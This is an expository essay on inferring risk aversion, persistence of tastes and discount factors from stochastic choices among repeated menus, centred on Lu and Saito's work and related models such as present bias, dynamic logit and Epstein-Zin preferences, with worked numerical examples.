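# Inferring discount factors and utility from repeated, variable choices

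## The inverse problem: from choices back to preferences

Choice theory usually starts with an agent's preferences and predicts its choices. In the inverse problem, an outside observer, the analyst, has a record of an agent's choices and tries to infer the preferences behind them, in particular how much the agent dislikes risk and how heavily it discounts the future. Economists face this problem when they estimate demand or saving, and machine-learning researchers face it when they try to recover a goal from demonstrations. The problem is harder when the agent does not always make the same choice from the same options.

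Suppose an agent chooses every day between $3 for sure and a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. Some days it takes the $3 and some days the flip. The same offer comes back the next day, whatever the agent chose and however the coin fell. This example comes from *Repeated Choice*, a working paper by the economists Lu and Saito that is forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics* as *A repeated-choice foundation for stochastic choice* (2026).

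Suppose the agent takes the $3 on 40 days in 100. The flip pays $5 on average, so an agent that cared only about averages would never take the $3, and on those 40 days it must have been somewhat cautious. A common way to measure this caution is to assume that c dollars are worth c^(1−r) to the agent, where r measures risk aversion and r = 0 means indifference to risk. The two options then tie at r ≈ 0.42. The obvious reading is that the agent's r was above 0.42 on 40 days and below it on the other 60. Raising the sure amount to $4 moves the tie to about 0.24, so a series of such offers would trace out how r varies from day to day. We seem to learn nothing from the frequency about how much the agent values the future, since tomorrow looks the same whichever option it takes.

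The obvious reading is correct only if the agent treats tomorrow in a particular way, and seeing why takes some machinery.

### What the agent maximises

Utility assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the option with the highest number. A gamble's number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A menu is the set of options the agent can choose from at a given time. In Lu and Saito's framework, an option is a lottery over what the agent consumes today and which menu it faces tomorrow, so "$3 for sure" is short for "$3 today and this same menu tomorrow". A repeated menu is one that returns after a fixed number of periods, whatever the agent chooses and whatever outcome occurs. Stochastic choice is the probability, or long-run frequency, with which the agent picks each option from a menu. Lu and Saito assume the analyst sees only these frequencies,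 not the order of the choices.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent puts on value one period later relative to value now. At δ = 0.9, a benefit ten days away counts for about 35% of the same benefit today. (Lu and Saito write β for this, but β has another meaning in the literature on present bias, so δ is less likely to confuse.) The continuation value is the value the agent expects from everything after the present period, assuming it chooses well later.

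The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these together:

$$V_s(z)=\max_{p\in z}\ \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\,w_s(c)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{s'}(z')\mid s\big]\Big]$$

Here z is today's menu and s is the agent's state, such as its mood or private news, which the agent knows but the analyst does not. w_s(c) is the utility of consuming c today in that state. Tomorrow brings a menu z′ and a new state s′, and V_{s′}(z′) is the value of that menu in that state. The inner expectation averages this value over tomorrow's possible states given today's, and δ discounts the resulting continuation value. The outer expectation averages over the option's lottery (heads or tails), and the maximum is taken over the options p on the menu. V appears on both sides because the agent expects to solve the same kind of problem again tomorrow. Lu and Saito also multiply current utility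 by 1 − δ, which for a fixed δ only changes the scale.

An agent that obeys this equation has standard utility, the sum of current utility and discounted continuation value, which is linear in the continuation value. On a day when r = 0.5, the $3 in the daily offer has a utility of about 1.73 and the flip about 1.58. Both options lead to the same menu tomorrow, so the agent adds the same discounted continuation value to each and prefers the $3 by the same margin whether δ is 0.1 or 0.99. The obvious reading of the offer is therefore right for this agent, including that the offer shows nothing about discounting. To learn δ, the analyst needs options that trade something today against something later.

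### Where the variation comes from

Choices vary because the state s varies, and s can be interpreted in two ways. In the individual interpretation, s is the state of a single agent, which changes over time, and a choice probability is the share of days on which an option is best. In the population interpretation, s represents differences between agents that the analyst cannot see, and the probability is the share of agents who prefer the option. Lu and Saito associate the individual interpretation with the subject's origins in psychology, in work such as Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959); the population interpretation developed once economists adopted the same models to study differences between people.

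If the $3 is chosen 40% of the time, the choices could come from one agent that is cautious two days in five or from a crowd in which two people in five are cautious every day. These explanations give different forecasts when the analyst follows one person for a second week, because only the first lets that person's caution change from day to day. An agent that knows its mood may change also has a reason to want a varied menu tomorrow, which an agent with fixed tastes lacks.

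Lu and Saito use one reading in place of the other in an example about phone insurance, by assuming that each agent's state tomorrow is a fresh draw from the same distribution that describes the population today. They note that it is enough for each agent's long-run distribution of states to match the population's. This is still a strong assumption, because it means that each person, watched for long enough, would pass through the whole range of attitudes found in the population.

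Either way, the analyst needs a rule that links values to frequencies, and the usual one is the logit rule. Each option has a value v, and on each occasion the agent adds a random shock to each option's value and takes the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and out comes a very simple formula:

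$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=v(a)-v(b)$$

The log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values. If an agent takes the $3 over the flip on 73 days in 100, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So the $3 is worth about one unit more than the flip.

The unit of value is the size of the shocks, because doubling both the gap in value and the shocks leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. Adding the same amount to both values also leaves them unchanged, so the analyst can recover only differences in value. The v in the formula is the option's whole value, including its continuation value. The log odds therefore equal w(a) − w(b) + δ[V(a) − V(b)], where V(a) is the continuation value after choosing a. The bracketed term is zero when both options lead to the same future, and inference becomes much harder when they don't.

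### Discounting that depends on the date

A constant δ gives a payoff t periods away the weight δ^t. Under this rule, called exponential discounting, an agent's preference between an earlier and a later date stays the same no matter when the agent is asked. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, doubt that people behave this way. They consider a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They write that virtually everyone asked on February 1 prefers the seven hours, but that when April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off.

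The standard way to capture such present bias is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Harris and Laibson, in *Instantaneous Gratification*, write as the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The extra parameter β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight on every future period by the same proportion. With β = 1, the weights are exponential again. If β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, then on February 1 the agent prefers seven hours to eight, because both dates lie in the future and β applies to both. On April 1, the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 6.4, so the agent waits.

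For this pair of dates, the reversal requires β below 7/8, or 0.875. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* and estimated β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.75 for non-monetary rewards. For effort, the closest match to the April example, present bias was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption. Present bias is therefore a plausible explanation of the reversal for chores, but an analyst who measured β with cash would miss most of that bias.

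Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguish two properties of exponential discounting. Time separability means that the rate at which the agent will trade consumption between two periods does not depend on how much it consumes in any other period. Stationarity means that this rate is the same for every pair of neighbouring periods. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which models present bias, keeps time separability and gives up stationarity only between now and the next period.

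A present-biased agent disagrees with its later self, so its behaviour also depends on whether it predicts the disagreement. O'Donoghue and Rabin call an agent sophisticated if it knows exactly what its future preferences will be, and naive if it believes they will match its present ones. Suppose a job takes 7 hours on Monday, 8 on Tuesday, 9 on Wednesday and 11 on Thursday, the last possible day, and β is again 0.8. On Monday the naive agent compares 7 hours now with 8 hours tomorrow, which feel like 6.4, and waits. It waits again on Tuesday (8 against 7.2) and Wednesday (9 against 8.8), so it works 11 hours on Thursday. The sophisticated agent knows on Tuesday that it would put the job off on Wednesday. It therefore compares 8 hours now with 11 hours on Thursday, which feel like 8.8, and does the job on Tuesday.

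The two agents have identical preferences, with β = 0.8. An analyst who sees the job done on Thursday and assumes the agent is sophisticated will conclude that β is below 0.64, because only a bias that severe would make a sophisticated agent wait so long. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. Alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs make sense only for someone who expects to lack self-control later, yet people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking keep predicting that they will manage it tomorrow.

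### Identification, and two ways to go wrong

A parameter is identified if only one value of it could have produced the data, given unlimited data of the kind observed. Suppose an analyst only observes an agent choosing between rewards now and rewards next period. Even if the analyst knows the utility function, these choices reveal only the product βδ. If the product is 0.74, the agent may have no present bias (β = 1) and a δ of 0.74, or a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.99. The first agent gives much less weight to rewards many periods away than the second does, but no number of further choices between now and next period would distinguish them. A few choices between next period and the one after would, because β applies equally to both rewards and cancels out.

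The analyst usually does not know the utility function either, so a guess about its shape affects the estimate of β. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki avoid this problem with an experiment that keeps two reward sizes fixed and varies only when the rewards arrive, until the subject switches from the patient choice to the impatient one. For given discount parameters, the switching point does not depend on utility, so it bounds β and δ without any assumption about the value of money.

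An analyst who explains each choice by current payoffs alone, a static analyst for short, can go wrong in two separate ways.

An analyst might ignore that the same menu returns. This does no harm with standard utility, because the continuation value is the same for both options and cancels out. It can matter when the agent's preferences are not separable over time. The utility lost by getting $0 today may then depend on the continuation value, even though that value is the same whichever option the agent takes. The best-known example is Epstein–Zin preferences, which have separate parameters for risk aversion and the desire for smooth consumption over time. Lu and Saito compute a case in which an agent that would always take the $3 over the coin flip in a one-off choice takes the coin flip more than 80% of the time when the offer returns daily.

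The other mistake is to ignore that a choice changes the future. Suppose tails ends the daily offer for good, and the agent has standard utility, no risk aversion and a δ of 0.9. Taking $3 every day is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Flipping once and then taking the $3 on every later day, if the offer survives, is worth 5 + 0.9 × ½ × 30 = 18.5, and flipping every day is worth about 9. The agent therefore takes the $3 every time. An analyst who treats each choice as isolated would put its r above 0.42 when the true value is zero, mistaking patience for risk aversion. With a δ below about 0.57, the same agent would flip. Knowing more about the agent's attitude to smooth consumption would not correct the error, because the analyst has left out what the choice leads to.

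Both hazards can be present in a single record. Harold Zuercher decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses, and in 1987 the economist John Rust used his decisions to estimate a dynamic discrete choice model, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a few actions that affect future states. A new engine costs money today but reduces breakdowns later, so Rust's model includes the effect of each choice on the future. It also assumes separable preferences. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, dropped that assumption, fitted the same data better, and rejected the hypothesis of separability. They report that assuming separability where it fails biases the estimate of the agent's attitude to risk. This one case cannot show how common non-separable preferences are, but it does show that an analyst can model the consequences of every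 choice and still infer the wrong preferences.

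## What choices from repeated menus reveal

If the agent has standard utility, the daily offer of $3 or a coin flip shows how often it is cautious, but not whether one cautious day tends to follow another or how much weight the agent puts on tomorrow. An analyst who can offer other menus can learn both. For a particular model of the agent, Lu and Saito prove that choice frequencies from pairs of options, collected over all repeated menus, fit only one account of how the agent's preferences vary and change over time.

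### Menus, moods and frequencies

Every option in this model leads to a menu tomorrow, whose options lead to further menus, so one menu contains a tree of later ones. Lu and Saito call the $3-or-flip menu 1-period because every branch returns to it after one day. In a t-period menu, every branch returns to the starting menu after t days. The agent may face other menus in between, and its choices may affect which ones.

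The menu returns on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent's mood, so the record doesn't over-represent one mood. Repeated menus can also approximate any other menu by letting a one-off decision run for t days before starting it again. When t is large, the restart is so distant that it hardly matters. Lu and Saito add that the menu doesn't have to be certain to return, as long as the agent's choices don't affect the probability that it does.

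The agent's hidden state, which we can think of as its mood, follows a Markov process, meaning that the odds for tomorrow's state depend on today's state and on nothing earlier. The agent knows these odds and the analyst doesn't. The agent's utility from consuming c today and facing menu z tomorrow is

$$u_t(c,z)=\varphi_{s_t}\Big(c,\ \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[\max_{p\in z}u_{t+1}(p)\Big]\Big)$$

This extends the Bellman equation. The continuation value is again the expectation given today's state s_t, but a function φ, which Lu and Saito call the aggregator, now combines it with today's consumption. The aggregator must be continuous and increase with the continuation value, but it need not add its two inputs. The equation therefore covers standard utility, Epstein–Zin preferences and many other cases.

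An option's long-run share of choices can be the same for every starting mood only if moods aren't permanent. Lu and Saito assume that, whatever today's mood, each mood's chance of occurring tomorrow is at least some fixed fraction of its long-run share of days. This rules out permanent moods, and also an agent who strictly alternates between cautious and bold days. If a menu returned every second day, that agent would always face it in the same mood, and the choice frequencies would depend on the agent's starting mood.

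### How frequencies reveal whether moods last

Lu and Saito prove in their first theorem that if two agents choose with the same frequencies from every two-option repeated menu, they must have the same utility process. This means they have the same preferences, in the same proportions, with the same odds of moving from one to another. Only the labelling of states remains undetermined, since the analyst could always split one state into two that behave identically.

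An agent whose mood changes at random every morning and an agent whose moods last for weeks could both take the $3 on half of all days, so an analyst who has only the totals can't tell them apart. The agents differ in what they are willing to give up to keep tomorrow's options open.

We can measure each option by the chance of winning $10 that the agent considers equally good. The $3 is as good as a 60% chance on a cautious day and a 30% chance on a bold day. The coin flip is as good as a 50% chance on either. Suppose a changeable agent is cautious or bold with equal probability each morning, while a steady agent wakes up in the previous day's mood nine times in ten. Both are cautious half the time, so both take the $3 on half of all days.

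Every second day, the analyst offers each agent a choice about tomorrow. The agent can leave tomorrow's choice between the $3 and the fair coin open, or commit now to a weighted coin that pays $10 with a probability of 53%. For the changeable agent, the open menu is always worth a 55% chance of $10, the average of 60% and 50%, so it never commits. For the steady agent, the open menu is worth 59% on a cautious day (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50) and 51% on a bold day, so it commits only on bold days, which are half of all days. The analyst can therefore tell the agents apart by their commitment rates, 0% and 50%, without knowing the order of any choices.

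Lu and Saito explain the theorem with the same intuition, that less predictable tastes make larger menus more valuable. More exactly, they make a larger menu more valuable relative to its best single option. In the example, the open menu is worth 55% on average to both agents. The changeable agent gains five points from it, because the best option it could choose today for tomorrow is the fair coin, at 50%. The steady agent gains only two points on a cautious day and one on a bold day, because it can predict tomorrow's mood and so choose almost as well today.

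### What behaviour fits the model

Lu and Saito also give five axioms and prove that choice frequencies satisfy all five exactly when an agent of this kind could have produced them. Each axiom rules out a recognisable type of behaviour.

The first axiom combines several conditions that economists already used for random choice at a single date. Adding an option to a menu must never make the agent more likely to choose an option that was already there. This excludes decoy effects, in which an unattractive third offer leads more people to choose the $3. The agent must also never choose a blend of two options when both are on the menu, which excludes a taste for hedging. The remaining, more technical conditions include a limit on how steeply utility can change, and Lu and Saito say identification would fail without such a limit.

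Continuation Linearity requires that if the agent ranks one menu for tomorrow above another, blending both with the same third menu does not change the ranking. With this axiom, the agent values a menu by the average value of its best option. The axiom also prevents today's consumption from changing tomorrow's tastes. Lu and Saito note that a weaker version would allow for habits, or for an agent that tries things to find out whether it likes them.

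The next condition is that if the agent always chooses one thing over another, it must still always do so when both are delayed by a day. A procrastinator with a constant present bias breaks this condition, because it always puts a chore off on the day but never does so when choosing in advance. So the model excludes the kind of present bias that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, at least in an agent that shows it every time.

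Average Stationarity applies when an agent's choices vary. The analyst offers the agent a menu against many mixtures of the best and worst possible futures, and uses how often the agent chooses the menu to work out its average value across the agent's moods. The condition requires this average to stay the same when everything is delayed by a day. An agent that is cautious on half of all days but expects to be cautious on 80% of them would violate the condition, because it would consistently misjudge how much it will value tomorrow's menu.

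An agent of this kind never chooses a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it. The last axiom requires this preference for flexibility to hold after slight changes to both menus. It rules out agents whose mood never changes, because they would gain nothing from options that appeal only in another mood.

Every axiom covers infinitely many menus, so no analyst could fully confirm any of them. But a single clear violation would be enough to reject the model, and the preference for flexibility is easy to test, since a person who pays to have cake removed from tomorrow's menu violates it.

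### Why discounting needs a two-day menu

In the standard case, the aggregator is

$$\varphi_s(c,v)=(1-\delta_s)\,w_s(c)+\delta_s\,v$$

where v is the continuation value, and the discount factor has a subscript because it, too, can vary with the agent's mood. Even large swings in it leave no trace in the daily offer. The continuation value cancels as before, and the factor 1 − δ_s multiplies the current utility of both options, so it can't change which is larger.

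Lu and Saito prove a converse, which gives the analyst a test. When every option in a menu leads to the same menu tomorrow, the analyst can replace tomorrow's menu with a different one and check whether the choice frequencies change. If such replacements never change them, and the same holds for common menus further in the future, the agent must have standard utility. Testing only tomorrow's menu isn't enough, because an agent can pass if current utility and continuation value simply add up, even when the continuation value enters non-linearly. Passing the tests for both one and two days ahead does establish standard utility.

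An agent's indifference between learning a lottery's result early or late also doesn't show that it has standard utility, because its discount factor can still depend on how much it consumes today. Winning $10 would then change the weight the agent puts on the future, and the continuation value would no longer cancel.

To learn about discounting under standard utility, Lu and Saito note, the analyst must offer menus that take at least two periods to repeat. The simplest gives the agent a choice every second day between an early reward (c₁ today and nothing tomorrow) and a late one (nothing today and c₂ tomorrow). Suppose that only the discount factor varies, that each day's draw is independent of the last, and that w(0) = 0. Write δ̄ for the average discount factor. The two options are then worth

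$$\text{early: }(1-\delta_s)\,w(c_1)+\delta_s K\qquad\quad \text{late: }\delta_s(1-\bar\delta)\,w(c_2)+\delta_s K$$

where K is the value, seen from tomorrow, of getting the menu back the day after. K is the same for both and cancels. The term 1 − δ̄ appears because tomorrow's discount factor will determine how much tomorrow's consumption counts, and today the agent knows only its average. The agent takes the early reward when

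$$w(c_1)\ \ge\ \frac{\delta_s(1-\bar\delta)}{1-\delta_s}\,w(c_2)$$

If the discount factor never varies, the fraction reduces to δ, as one would expect.

When the discount factor varies, the agent can behave more strangely, turning down money today for a smaller amount tomorrow. Let δ_s be 0.8 on half of all days and 0.9 on the other half, so that δ̄ = 0.85, and let the agent value money in proportion to its amount. The fraction is then 0.6 on impatient days and 1.35 on patient ones. Against $10 tomorrow, the agent never takes less than $6 today, takes anything between $6 and $13.50 half the time, and always takes more than $13.50. On a patient day it turns down $13 today for $10 tomorrow, even though its discount factor is 0.9.

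The weight 1 − δ_s in Lu and Saito's formula causes this. It makes a constant stream of consumption worth the same every day, however patient the agent feels, but it also makes current consumption count for less on patient days. On such a day, a dollar now gets a weight of 0.1, while a dollar tomorrow gets 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.135.

In their footnotes, Lu and Saito analyze a similar two-period choice without these weights, using w(c) + δ_s v. The condition for taking the early reward is then w(c₁) ≥ δ_s w(c₂), and the agent in the example would switch at $8 on impatient days and $9 on patient ones. The two formulas predict the same choices when the discount factor is constant but describe different agents when it varies. The analyst must therefore choose one before converting frequencies into discount factors.

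To recover the distribution of the fraction, the analyst holds c₂ at $10 and raises c₁ step by step. The share of early choices at each step equals the share of days on which the fraction is at or below c₁/c₂, so the steps together give the whole distribution. To convert the fraction to δ_s, the analyst also needs δ̄, which can be found by offering a choice between c₁ tomorrow and c₂ the day after. Today's discount factor multiplies both rewards in this choice and cancels, so the agent always switches where w(c₁) = δ̄ w(c₂), here at c₁ = $8.50. With δ̄ = 0.85, fractions of 0.6 and 1.35 correspond to discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9. An analyst who used the footnotes' formula would instead report 0.6 and 1.35 as the discount factors, and the value above 1 would be a sign that something was wrong.

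All this assumes that the analyst knows w. The analyst can infer w from menus that repeat daily, or avoid needing it by keeping the prize at $10 and varying the chance of winning it, for instance by offering a 60% chance today against a sure $10 tomorrow. An expected-utility agent values a 60% chance of a prize at 60% of the prize's utility, whatever that utility is.

### Random patience that looks like bias

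The same agent can easily appear to have a self-control problem. When offered $7 tomorrow or $10 the day after, it always waits for the $10, because $7 is below $8.50. When offered $7 now or $10 tomorrow, it takes the $7 on impatient days. An analyst who saw only those days would infer present bias.

If the $7 is replaced with $12, the error reverses, and the agent seems to care too much about the future. A day in advance, it always prefers the $12, but when the $12 is available now, it waits for the $10 on patient days.

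Lu and Saito point out that this matches quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a random bias. In the footnotes' formula, a payoff k days ahead has the weight δ_s δ̄^(k−1), which equals the quasi-hyperbolic weight βδ^k when δ = δ̄ and β = δ_s/δ̄. The agent looks present-biased when its discount factor is below average and future-biased when it is above. For the agent in the example, β would be 0.94 or 1.06, which is mild. Under the weighted formula, it would be 0.71 or 1.59. A swing of 0.1 in the discount factor is then enough to make the agent look more present-biased on impatient days than the average β of 0.75 that Cheung and colleagues estimated for non-monetary rewards.

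An analyst can still tell random patience from true present bias. A present-biased agent reverses its choices in only one direction, while an agent with random patience reverses them in both. A sophisticated present-biased agent may also pay to have the $7 removed from tomorrow's menu, because it expects to take the money and would now prefer not to. The agent with random patience would never pay for this, because it values tomorrow's menu by the preferences it will have tomorrow, and on an impatient day those preferences favor taking the $7.

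### Other models, other data

How much an analyst can recover depends on what they observe and where the randomness enters. In *Random Intertemporal Choice*, Lu and Saito (2018) consider an agent that commits to one of several streams of future consumption, with no later choices. For each such choice, the agent draws a discount function, which gives a weight to every future date. Choices between pairs of streams are again enough to recover the distribution of these functions, and in an extension they also reveal how discounting and tastes vary together.

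This design is practical because an experimenter can ask for many such choices in one sitting and pay out one at random. It also allows for any decreasing pattern of discounting, including the constant present bias that the repeated model excludes. But it can't reveal what the agent expects its future moods to be, because those expectations don't affect the choice of an agent that never chooses again.

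The two models differ in how delaying both payments affects choice. Suppose the agent in the 2018 model draws a constant discount factor, which then applies to every later day. If it chooses $7 today over $10 tomorrow half the time, it will still choose the $7 half the time when both payments are delayed by a day. In the repeated model with independent moods, the same delay makes the agent choose the same payment every time, because today's mood affects only how it discounts between today and tomorrow.

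Frequencies that don't change with delay are still weak evidence of exponential discounting. Lu and Saito construct an agent that discounts by the same total amount over every two periods but splits that amount at random between the odd and even steps. Each draw produces preference reversals, but reversals in opposite directions cancel out across draws, so the frequencies look stable. To detect such an agent, the analyst needs menus of three streams whose rewards grow at a suitable rate with delay. An agent that discounts exponentially chooses the earliest or latest stream from these menus, never the middle one.

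Lu and Saito cite a two-year field experiment by Meier and Sprenger in which individuals' discounting changed while the distribution across people stayed the same. This gives some support to treating a population's choices as if they came from one agent observed over time, but a stable distribution doesn't show that each person's discounting varies over the whole distribution.

In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015), randomness comes from the act of choosing. At each date, every available action gets a fresh, independent shock of the kind behind the logit rule, including actions that only affect what the agent can do later. An analyst who observes choice probabilities at every date of a finite problem can identify current utility (up to a constant), the discount factor and a parameter for the dislike of large menus.

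The discount factor is easy to calculate in this model. Suppose the agent picks x over y on 73% of occasions when it receives its choice immediately, which means log odds of about 1. If it instead chooses a day before receiving the item, the gap in value is multiplied by δ while the shocks stay the same size, so the log odds become δ × 1. If the agent now picks x on 71% of occasions, the log odds are about 0.9, so δ is about 0.9. As the delay grows, the probability of picking x approaches 50%.

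In Lu and Saito's repeated model, the same 71% would show that moods persist instead of giving a discount factor. If moods were independent from day to day, the agent would make the same choice every time it chose a day ahead. Variation in those choices would therefore mean that today's mood changes what the agent expects to want tomorrow. Fudenberg and Strzalecki chose their approach partly because they found it implausible that choices made in advance would never vary. Shoppers' choices vary even when they buy tinned tuna to eat weeks later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki acknowledge that gradual learning about future tastes could also explain this variation, but it makes the model much harder to solve.

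The two models also differ on larger menus. An agent in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model with no dislike of choice values a second, equally good item because it brings another chance of a favourable shock. With δ = 0.9, the agent would pick the two-item menu over the one-item menu about 65% of the time. As the dislike of choice grows, that share falls to 50% and then below. Lu and Saito's agent never picks a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it, unless the two are tied.

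Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, object to models that attach random shocks to actions, because an agent in such a model will more often than not decide early, even when waiting would lose nothing and bring useful information. They also examine a stopping problem in which the agent can take a product now or wait and choose between two. In this problem, an analyst who assumes shocks to actions will estimate a higher discount factor than one who assumes that only the value of consumption varies.

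Frick and colleagues assume the analyst has richer data than in Lu and Saito's work. The analyst sees how often people make each choice, given the menus they faced and the choices they made before. These data show directly whether tastes persist. If people who bought organic milk last week are more likely than others to buy it this week, past choices carry information about present tastes. But past choices also limit what the analyst can observe, since parents who pick a school with three after-school options never face the two-option menu at the other school. Frick and colleagues solve this problem with lotteries. Some parents apply to the first school, lose the draw and end up at the second, and their choices there show what the parents who got into the first school would have chosen.

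Even these data don't identify the discount factor in Frick and colleagues' general model. Doubling all of tomorrow's utilities and halving the discount factor would leave every choice the same. They recover the discount factor in a special case, where the agent has fixed tastes and gradually learns what they are. Current utility is then always an estimate of the same underlying quantity, so its scale can't change from one period to the next.

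Lu and Saito instead fix the scale by assuming that, in every mood, consuming the maximum forever has a utility of 1 and consuming nothing forever has a utility of 0. This is a substantive assumption, because an agent could care twice as much about everything on cautious days. Such an agent would give those days double weight when it valued tomorrow's menu. Its choices would look like those of an agent that expected too many cautious days, and Average Stationarity excludes both kinds of agent.

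### What the theorem demands

Lu and Saito's analyst knows every frequency exactly, but even estimating one takes a long time. For the changeable agent, an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 2,400 observations, which is more than six years at one choice a day. The steady agent's mood today is usually the same as yesterday's, so each observation adds less information, and the same precision takes nearly 60 years.

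The theorem also requires choice frequencies from every two-option repeated menu, including elaborate ones that lead through many other menus before returning. A repeated menu, taken literally, determines what the agent can consume for the rest of time, so a single agent could face only one. The analyst therefore needs many identical agents, or an agent that doesn't anticipate a switch to the next menu. Lu and Saito's proof shows that the frequencies contain enough information in principle to identify preferences, but it gives no procedure for estimating them from a modest number of menus.

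Finally, the agent must have correct expectations about its own moods, and choice frequencies can't fully test this. An agent that is wrong about how often it will be cautious in the long run violates the axioms, but one that is wrong only about how long each mood lasts does not. If the steady agent believed that its mood carried over 19 times in 20, when it really carries over nine times in ten, it would still satisfy all five axioms. The analyst would then recover the persistence that the agent believes in and mistake it for the real one. With a dated record of choices, the analyst could detect the error by counting how often one cautious day follows another. Lu and Saito leave such records to future work.

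## The bias from ignoring that the menu returns

Apart from discounting, an agent with standard utility dislikes getting $10 today and nothing tomorrow exactly as much as it dislikes a coin flip between $10 and nothing, because the curvature of one function, w, determines both. But a person could be happy having much more in some weeks than in others and still hate to gamble. Epstein–Zin preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989, allow for such a person. Preferences of this broader kind, called recursive, are now common in economics. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) lists uses that range from asset pricing and precautionary saving to climate change.

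These preferences also determine which way a static analyst who ignores the menu's return will misjudge the agent's risk aversion, and by how much.

### Separating risk from smoothness

The agent has three parameters. Relative risk aversion (RRA) is the r of the earlier examples. The parameter ψ measures the desire for smooth consumption, and its inverse, 1/ψ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the agent moves consumption between periods when interest rates change. The discount factor is δ, as before. In Lu and Saito's version, all three can vary with the agent's mood, and both RRA and ψ are below 1.

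Let W be the sure daily amount, paid for ever, that the agent considers as good as its actual future from tomorrow on. If the agent consumes c today, its whole prospect is then as good as a sure daily amount of

$$W_{\text{now}}=\Big[(1-\delta)\,c^{1-\psi}+\delta\,W^{1-\psi}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1-\psi}}$$

Only ψ and δ appear here, because this step combines today with the future and involves no risk. When the agent faces a gamble, it averages W_now raised to the power 1 − RRA over the possible outcomes. Writing v for W^(1−RRA) puts both steps into one aggregator:

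$$\varphi(c,v)=\Big[(1-\delta)\,c^{1-\psi}+\delta\,v^{\frac{1-\psi}{1-\mathrm{RRA}}}\Big]^{\frac{1-\mathrm{RRA}}{1-\psi}}$$

If ψ equals RRA, both fractions become 1 and the formula reduces to standard utility, with the continuation value added on. Otherwise the continuation value and today's consumption are in the same bracket, which is raised to a power, and the continuation value doesn't cancel when the agent compares two options.

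### Wanting to know early

The same exponents determine whether the agent wants uncertainty to end early or late. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two lotteries that both pay $5 in the first period and either $10 or nothing in the second. In one, the agent learns the second payment in the first period, and in the other it has to wait. An agent has a preference for early resolution of uncertainty if it always prefers to know sooner, even though it can't use the information, and a preference for late resolution if it always prefers to wait.

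Take an agent with δ = 0.9, ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5. Its aggregator is

$$\varphi(c,v)=\sqrt{0.1\,c+0.9\,v^2}$$

Suppose the agent gets $5 today, a fair coin decides whether it gets $10 or nothing tomorrow, and it gets nothing afterwards. Tomorrow's $10 is worth √(0.1 × 10) = 1, and nothing is worth 0. If the coin is tossed today, the lottery is worth ½√(0.5 + 0.9) + ½√0.5, or about 0.945. If it is tossed tomorrow, the agent averages 1 and 0 before combining the result with today's $5, and gets √(0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.851. The agent would give up $1.55 of today's $5 to have the coin tossed a day sooner.

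In general, an Epstein–Zin agent prefers early resolution when ψ is below RRA and late resolution when ψ is above it. An economist who sets risk aversion and smoothing therefore also sets the attitude to timing, intentionally or not. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) quote Epstein and Zin's 1989 warning that the three seem "intertwined". Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, complained that economists who used such preferences to explain asset prices had examined risk aversion and substitution carefully but ignored what their parameters implied about timing. They proposed judging the parameters by how much the agent would pay for early news. By that standard the agent above looks rather odd, because it pays nearly a third of today's money for news it can't use.

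The direction of the static analyst's error depends on whether people prefer uncertainty to be resolved early or late. Lu and colleagues find the experimental evidence inconclusive and suspect that the preference varies with context. Researchers in macroeconomics and finance often assume that people prefer early resolution, which seems reasonable when the news concerns the size of a gain. But a patient may well prefer to hear about a fatal disease later.

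### One agent, three schedules

The same agent now chooses between $3 and the coin flip. If the choice is made once and nothing follows it, v is zero and the aggregator reduces to a multiple of √c. The agent therefore takes the $3 (1.73 against 1.58), as in the earlier example with r = 0.5.

When the offer returns every day, the value of always flipping must satisfy

$$v=\tfrac12\sqrt{1+0.9\,v^2}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0.9\,v^2}$$

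which gives v ≈ 2.207. If the agent takes the $3 today and goes back to flipping tomorrow, it gets √(0.3 + 0.9 × 2.207²), or about 2.164. So it flips, today and every day. Nothing about its preferences has changed since the one-off choice.

Because ψ is zero, the agent doesn't mind uneven consumption and cares only about the discounted total. It values a future of daily flips the same as a sure $4.87 a day (2.207 squared), which acts like existing wealth. In these units, the total is 4.38 or 5.38 if the agent flips today's coin, and 4.68 if it takes the $3. The square root is nearly straight over that range, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. In the one-off choice, the coin gives a total of 0 or 1, and the square root bends sharply between them.

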